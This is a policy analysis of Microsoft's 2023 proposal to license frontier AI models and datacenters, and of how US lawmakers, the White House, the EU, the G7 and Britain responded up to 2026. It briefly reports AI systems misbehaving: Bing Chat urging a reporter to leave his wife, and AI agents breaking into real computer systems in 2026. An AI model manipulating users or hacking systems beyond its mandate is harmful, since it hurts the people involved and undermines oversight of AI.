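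A regulator could more believably threaten to suspend Azure's license now that OpenAI uses more hosts. When OpenAI depended entirely on Azure, a suspension would have shut down ChatGPT as well. OpenAI could now move some of its work elsewhere, although few operators keep enough idle chips to take over a service used by hundreds of millions of people.

The changes also weaken the claim that a datacenter license would mainly help Microsoft. Oracle and Amazon would also gain, and Microsoft can no longer count on OpenAI's next contract. The broader concern about small operators remains, since most of OpenAI's spending still goes to a few very large companies.

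Microsoft's conflict of interest has grown even though it has lost its exclusive rights. It recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). It took in $10 billion from OpenAI the following quarter, nearly 11 percent of its total revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). An analysis of company filings, described in Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026), traced about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

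At the latest rate, Microsoft would lose about $110 million for each day it refused to serve OpenAI. If a law relied on Microsoft to cut off an unlicensed OpenAI model, Microsoft would have to accept that loss and damage a company in which it is a major shareholder. The regulator would therefore need its own access to the records and the power to order a shutdown.

Sweezy (2026) reported in June, in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, that Microsoft is also developing its own frontier models. Under the 2023 plan, Microsoft would need a license for each of these models and would probably run them in its own licensed datacenters, where it would be checking itself.

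## How Congress, the White House and other governments responded

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework a few days before Smith testified in September 2023. It called for licenses and an independent regulator, as Microsoft had, but did not propose licensing datacenters. Few policymakers in Washington or abroad have since taken up datacenter licensing.

### What the senators' framework contained

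The framework, a short outline that Senator Blumenthal's office published, overlaps with Microsoft's plan on some subjects and departs from it on others.

| Subject | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Microsoft's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | The few models at or near the frontier |
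| Regulator | An independent oversight body | Preferably a new agency |
| License conditions | Risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, incident reports | Notice before training, risk assessment, inside and outside testing, monitoring |
| Datacenters | No license | A license for operators |
| Customer checks | None | Know your customer |
| Liability | Enforcement by the oversight body, and private lawsuits | Not part of the licensing plan |
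| AI-made media | Watermarks or other technical disclosures for deepfakes | Labels for images, video and audio |
| "Safety brakes" | Notice when AI makes a decision about someone, and a right to human review | A way to disengage AI that runs critical infrastructure |

The model licenses are similar, but the senators' version covered more models. The senators named GPT-4, which was already on sale, whereas Altman had proposed licenses for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. They also included models used for facial recognition, which can be small and cheap to train.

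The framework does not make clear how much power the license would have given the oversight body, so a bill would have had to settle this. It requires companies to "register" with the body, and registration alone would not let the body refuse anyone. But the framework also sets conditions and refers to audits of "companies seeking licenses", which suggests that the body could deny a license.

Two of the senators' ideas would have restrained companies in ways Microsoft's outline did not. One was strong conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, to keep the industry from capturing the agency or hiring away its officials. Those rules would have mattered to Microsoft, which was offering to help governments write the license requirements.

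The other was liability, which would have let people harmed by an AI system sue the company themselves, without waiting for the regulator to act. The senators also wanted Congress to make clear that AI companies could not use Section 230, the 1996 provision that generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. A license is meant to prevent harm and does not compensate people who have already suffered it. Under the framework, a company with a valid license could still have had to pay damages.

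The closest the framework came to Microsoft's proposed datacenter license was a call for export controls and sanctions on advanced models and hardware going to China, Russia and other adversaries. Those measures would not have regulated how operators secured datacenters in the United States.

The parts of the framework that match Microsoft's blueprint seem to have come more from Altman than from Microsoft. At the end of the September hearing, Blumenthal said he could tie the framework's proposals to specific comments by "Sam Altman or others who have testified before", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Altman had called for licenses nine days before Microsoft published its blueprint. CSET noted that its executive director had also told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency "to license AI software".

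Microsoft may still have had some influence. Blumenthal mentioned conversations with Smith before the hearing, and the phrase "safety brakes" is unusual, so the senators' staff may have taken it from the blueprint. If so, they changed its meaning, since a right to human review would not stop an AI system from blacking out a region.

### Where the senators stood

Seven senators attended the hearing on September 12, and only some of them spent their time on licensing.

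Blumenthal, the most enthusiastic, hoped to have legislation by the end of the year and told colleagues who thought existing laws were enough that "there will be regulation." He asked Smith whether a licensing regime and an oversight body would be sufficient. Smith called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but not enough by itself, because existing agencies would still have work to do. Blumenthal agreed that they should keep their roles, while the new body adapted their rules and wrote others.

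Blumenthal also took up customer checks, which his framework had left out. Smith had presented them mostly as a way to find out who was abusing a system, but Blumenthal wanted them to support export controls. He said a company leasing out a supercomputer had to make sure that its customer was not China's military, the People's Liberation Army. This is the best evidence from the hearing that a senator was adopting one of Microsoft's ideas, because he attributed it to Smith. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has much the same aim, but three years and two administrations separate it from that exchange.

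Hawley had co-written the framework, but he questioned Smith about Microsoft and asked almost nothing about how a license would work. Hawley said Bing Chat accepted users as young as 13, and he wanted Smith to promise to raise the age, at one point suggesting 18. He reminded Smith that the chatbot had urged a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. Smith replied that the reporter had spent two hours trying to break the system and that Microsoft had fixed the problem the next day. Smith declined to commit to a new age limit, arguing that a chatbot could help an eighth grader with algebra.

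When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft, Smith said he was not asking for trust and that this was why "you have a licensing obligation." Hawley fairly pointed out that no such obligation existed. Children could already use the product, but the law Smith cited to reassure their parents had not been written.

Hawley then said he feared that AI would eliminate first jobs, such as taking orders at a drive-through. He also wanted Microsoft to consider leaving China, where it had about 10,000 employees but earned only 1.5 percent of its revenue. Smith answered that American companies operating there were better off storing their data with Microsoft than with a Chinese company, but Hawley was not persuaded. Although he supported licensing, he was not an ally of Microsoft, and his support seems to have come from distrust of large technology companies.

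Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana said Congress was not close to being able to write "a bill that looks like somebody designed it on purpose" and expected it to take small steps instead. His own small step was a bill with Senator Brian Schatz that would give consumers the right to know when AI had generated something and who owned the system.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was receptive to customer checks, but the transcript does not show her endorsing them. When she asked how companies could fight Chinese influence campaigns, Smith proposed a know-your-customer rule. She compared it to the systems banks use and restated his position. Smith said Microsoft also wanted a "Know Your Cloud" requirement, and Blackburn said "Okay" and moved on to surveillance.

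Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii worried about unintended consequences and about false stories that foreign propagandists had spread after the Maui wildfires. Senator Amy Klobuchar focused on elections, and that day she introduced a bill with Hawley and two other senators to ban deceptive AI-generated content in campaigns. Ossoff pressed for a definition of what a license would cover.

### Hartzog's objection

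Hartzog, the law professor who testified beside Smith, thought the discussion risked stopping at "half measures" such as audits, assessments and certifications, which he considered necessary but not sufficient. In his view, companies turn such procedures into box-checking exercises and carry on with the business that caused the harm. He also considered transparency, efforts to reduce bias, and ethical principles insufficient. A company can disclose how a harmful system works, for example, without making it less harmful.

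He wanted lawmakers to regulate how companies design AI systems, impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that customers cannot sign away, and ban some uses, such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. He argued that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a system should exist.

The witnesses all agreed that half measures were bad, and Smith told the senators that Hartzog was right. Hirono asked what "half measures" meant for a technology that people can use in almost any endeavor. Hartzog later gave a usable test, which was whether a rule disrupts the financial incentives behind the harm.

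Microsoft's model license looks weak by Hartzog's test, because nearly all its conditions are procedures of the kind he distrusted. Unlike an audit, a license would let a regulator keep a profitable product off the market by refusing approval, but Microsoft had proposed no standard for refusal. Hartzog's prohibitions would be easier to apply, but they would do little to stop someone from using a frontier model to design a virus, because that danger comes from the model's capabilities, whatever its developer intended.

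### The White House commitments

President Biden's administration had started with voluntary promises from companies, which the White House announced on July 21 in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Seven companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments. They would test models before release, partly with independent experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. The other four commitments concerned marking AI-made content, reporting what models could and could not do, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

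The seven companies' shared commitments included neither licensing nor customer checks. Both appear only in Microsoft's own, longer list, which is good evidence that Microsoft wanted these rules and that the group had not agreed to them. The seven competitors were always likely to promise only what all of them could accept, and Google, for one, had not asked for a new regulator.

Some of Microsoft's additional promises applied to its own conduct. In the detailed text of its list, Microsoft went further than in the summary at the top and promised that outside experts would test any highly capable model it trained itself. It also promised to write a safety plan before it began training such a model, and it could do both without waiting for Congress.

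The same list included suggestions for an executive order. Microsoft wanted federal agencies that bought AI for critical decisions to buy only from suppliers that attested to following NIST's risk management framework. It also proposed model contract language, training for officials who buy AI, and a NIST office to promote the framework. This is a modest way to regulate, because a company that doesn't want to comply can choose not to sell to the government.

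### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, on subjects including civil rights, immigration, biological security and the government's own use of AI. Only a small part of it concerned frontier developers, and that part required them to submit reports rather than get permission.

The executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. Developers whose training runs passed the order's threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the training process and model weights, and how their models performed in safety tests. Separate provisions covered large computing clusters and foreign customers of American cloud providers.

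If a company trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and found in testing that the model was very good at breaking into computer networks, the order required the company to report the result but allowed it to release the model the next day. Microsoft's plan would have required the company to get a license first, and the regulator might at least have delayed the release.

A president probably could not have gone much further without Congress. The power to collect information does not include the power to forbid a product, and a general license for AI models would almost certainly have required a new law. It is therefore unclear from the order whether the administration rejected licensing or just lacked the authority to impose it.

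Several parts of the order resemble Microsoft's proposals, but Microsoft was at most one of several influences. Microsoft had asked for advance notice of large training runs, accepted compute as a first threshold, and wanted cloud companies to know their customers. The order also directed NIST to extend its risk framework to generative AI, though it did not adopt Microsoft's proposed rule that suppliers attest to following the framework. However, the customer checks began with Trump's 2021 order, and many researchers and companies were discussing ideas like the threshold and the test reports that summer. The July fact sheet mentions meetings with company leaders, experts and civil rights groups but doesn't credit any of them with a particular proposal.

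The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to make the developers' reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. He could end the reporting duties alone because they rested on an executive order, whereas repealing a licensing law would have required a vote in both houses of Congress.

### What became of the framework

The bill Blumenthal hoped for did not appear in 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a separate series of private forums on AI, starting the day after Smith's testimony. The forums led to a "roadmap" in May 2024 that called for $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense and left most regulatory questions to the Senate's committees.

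In December 2024, a different group of senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to evaluate models for national security risks. The bill would have required developers to meet testing and cybersecurity standards and prohibited them from deploying risky models. It expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

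Hawley and Blumenthal returned to frontier models in September 2025 with a narrower bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would bar a developer from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer took part in a Department of Energy testing program and gave the department what it asked for, which could include the code, training data and weights. The developer would get a report on the risks at the end, but the bill doesn't require the model to pass. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) somewhat overstates the bill in reporting that it would keep a model off the market until it met the required safety criteria.

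A developer could therefore cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and still release the model, which makes the bill weaker than a license. It is stronger than the 2023 order because a developer that refused to take part could not lawfully deploy its model. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, and a court could set it higher. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft recently averaged about $110 million a day, so the minimum fine would not stop a large developer for long.

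The bill differs from Microsoft's plan in two other ways. It counts releasing an open-source model as deployment, so a developer could not avoid testing by giving the weights away. It also makes the threshold hard to change, whereas Microsoft had expected governments to move quickly from a threshold based on compute to one based on capability. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but any new definition would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

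The bill would give the department 360 days to recommend standards, including "licensing requirements", and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. The senators, who had proposed a license in 2023, were now asking for evidence about whether and how to create one. That may be sensible, since the tests could supply a standard for refusing licenses, which both Microsoft's plan and the framework lacked. But it would delay a license by at least a year and require a second vote.

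Senators pursued other parts of the framework in separate bills. In October 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to verify users' ages, much as Hawley had demanded of Smith. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill in October 2026 that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable when the agents hack into computers. Hawley had announced the idea at a hearing the day before. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described his call for new regulation as putting him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

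Liability is the part of the framework that was missing from Microsoft's licensing plan, and it has proved at least as durable as licensing. It also requires less government work, because officials would not need to decide in advance whether a model is safe. But it works only if someone can trace the damage to a company that can pay for it.

### The bills of 2026

Pressure for legislation grew in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real systems and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly about their own companies' products. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the election.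 President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

The senators' letter cites the hacking incidents as the reason to act. Microsoft's 2023 arguments may have made licensing more familiar in Congress, but three years later lawmakers were persuaded mainly by the incidents.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. This blocking power may differ from licensing. If developers may release a model unless the government objects, the government has to find the problem in time, whereas a license makes the developer wait for approval, which could delay a release by months.

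Senator Mark Warner's proposals of July 2026 cover models and datacenters in separate bills. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that, under the model bill, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The bill defines frontier models by capability, as Microsoft preferred, and a board at NIST would choose the tests. But the NSA could only offer guidance, and developers would not need its approval or have to fix the problems it found. The law firm calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

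Warner's datacenter bill shares little with Microsoft's license except the buildings. It covers any facility that needs 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it is used for AI, and it requires public reports on electricity, water and backup power. At about 3 kilowatts per chip, 25 megawatts would run:

25,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 8,300 chips

The threshold is low enough to cover a fairly small AI operator. The operator would have to report how much water its cooling system used, but not whether an intruder could steal a model's weights. Separate provisions would deny a tax benefit to AI datacenters that did not meet a green-building standard.

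Microsoft had proposed enforcing safety rules at datacenters, but by 2026 many voters blamed them for higher electricity bills. In June, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction and expansion of datacenters until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation (Office of Representative Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A moratorium would leave existing datacenters running with whatever security they already had.

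The proposal closest to Microsoft's original license "to develop or deploy" comes from the left of the Democratic Party. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require laboratories to get a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on advanced AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The department would set the threshold for needing a permit, raise it as the technology advanced, and have complete access to the laboratories' datacenters. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

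*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would also prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced development until the regulator is running. Microsoft had proposed licensing as a way to let frontier development continue safely, but this bill combines permits with a ban on what several leading companies are trying to build. Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats may not support the bill.

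Even this bill would not require datacenter operators to get a license. Inspectors could enter a laboratory's datacenter because of the work done there, but a company that only rented out chips would apparently not need a permit. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for proposals on monitoring the cloud, Warner asked for utility data, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required customer checks. Microsoft's datacenter license, as the company described it, has had no comparable sponsor in Congress.

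### Europe and the G7

Microsoft offered other governments much the same plan. The G7, a group of large democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct in October 2023, four months after Smith asked for it to include licensing. The code recommends that developers assess risks, test their models, report incidents and secure their weights, but it doesn't include government licensing.

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and covers much of Microsoft's list of license conditions. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate other models based on their abilities or number of users, so the Act combines the two kinds of threshold that Microsoft had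 discussed.

The developer does not need a license or the Commission's approval to release the model, but the Commission can later restrict the model, order its withdrawal or impose a fine. These powers work for a hosted model but much less well for an open one.

The EU's AI Act has a requirement similar to Microsoft's "know your cloud" principle. Developers of models with systemic risk must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". A developer that rents chips would therefore have to consider how well its host protects the datacenter. A network security directive that the EU adopted in December 2022 also regulates the security of cloud and datacenter companies directly. The two laws cover some of what Microsoft's datacenter license would cover, without creating a special category for AI.

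The dates make it hard to credit Microsoft with most of this. The security directive came five months before the blueprint, and committees of the European Parliament approved their own rules for foundation models on May 11, 2023, two weeks before Microsoft published. Negotiators added the compute threshold in December, when Biden's order already contained one. Microsoft and its competitors lobbied in Brussels, but the main measures were already under discussion there.

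### Britain

Britain had taken the opposite approach in a March 2023 white paper, two months before the blueprint. The government decided against a new AI regulator and asked existing ones to apply a common set of principles. That October, in a submission for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Microsoft called for coordinated global licensing, which would have required a considerable change in British policy.

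The British government did not introduce a licensing requirement. At the AI safety summit it hosted in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognized the risks of frontier AI and promised cooperation. Britain also set up an institute to test models, and companies gave it access voluntarily. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill to impose them by the end of 2025.

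British policy moved further on datacenters. The government designated them critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and a bill introduced in November 2025 would have a regulator oversee the cybersecurity of large ones. Operators would have to manage their risks and report serious incidents. This looks more like Microsoft's datacenter license than any proposal in Congress does, but the government acted because hospitals, banks and public services depend on datacenters. The bill would apply to large datacenters whether or not they train frontier models, and it wouldn't require operators to check customers for a model license, since Britain doesn't issue one.

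### Microsoft's position after 2023

Microsoft does not appear to have formally withdrawn its call for licensing, but it gave the idea much less prominence after 2023. In January 2025, shortly before Trump took office, Smith published an essay, *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*, in which he asked for research funding, worker training and support for exports, and warned against heavy-handed regulation. He appeared with Altman at the Senate hearing that May, which was mostly about competing with China. Smith's emphasis suited the new administration, so it may have reflected what Microsoft thought it could get as much as what it believed.

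Microsoft also kept making voluntary commitments. In May 2024 it was one of 16 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks for frontier models, and it released its framework the following February. It signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025 and drafted the code of conduct for its own models in 2026. These commitments cover some of the testing and monitoring that a license would have required, but without a regulator that could refuse approval. Gao's report for Yicai described Microsoft in August 2026 as an opponent of early restrictions on models. This suggests that the company changed its position and not just its emphasis, though a single press account is weak evidence for a reversal.
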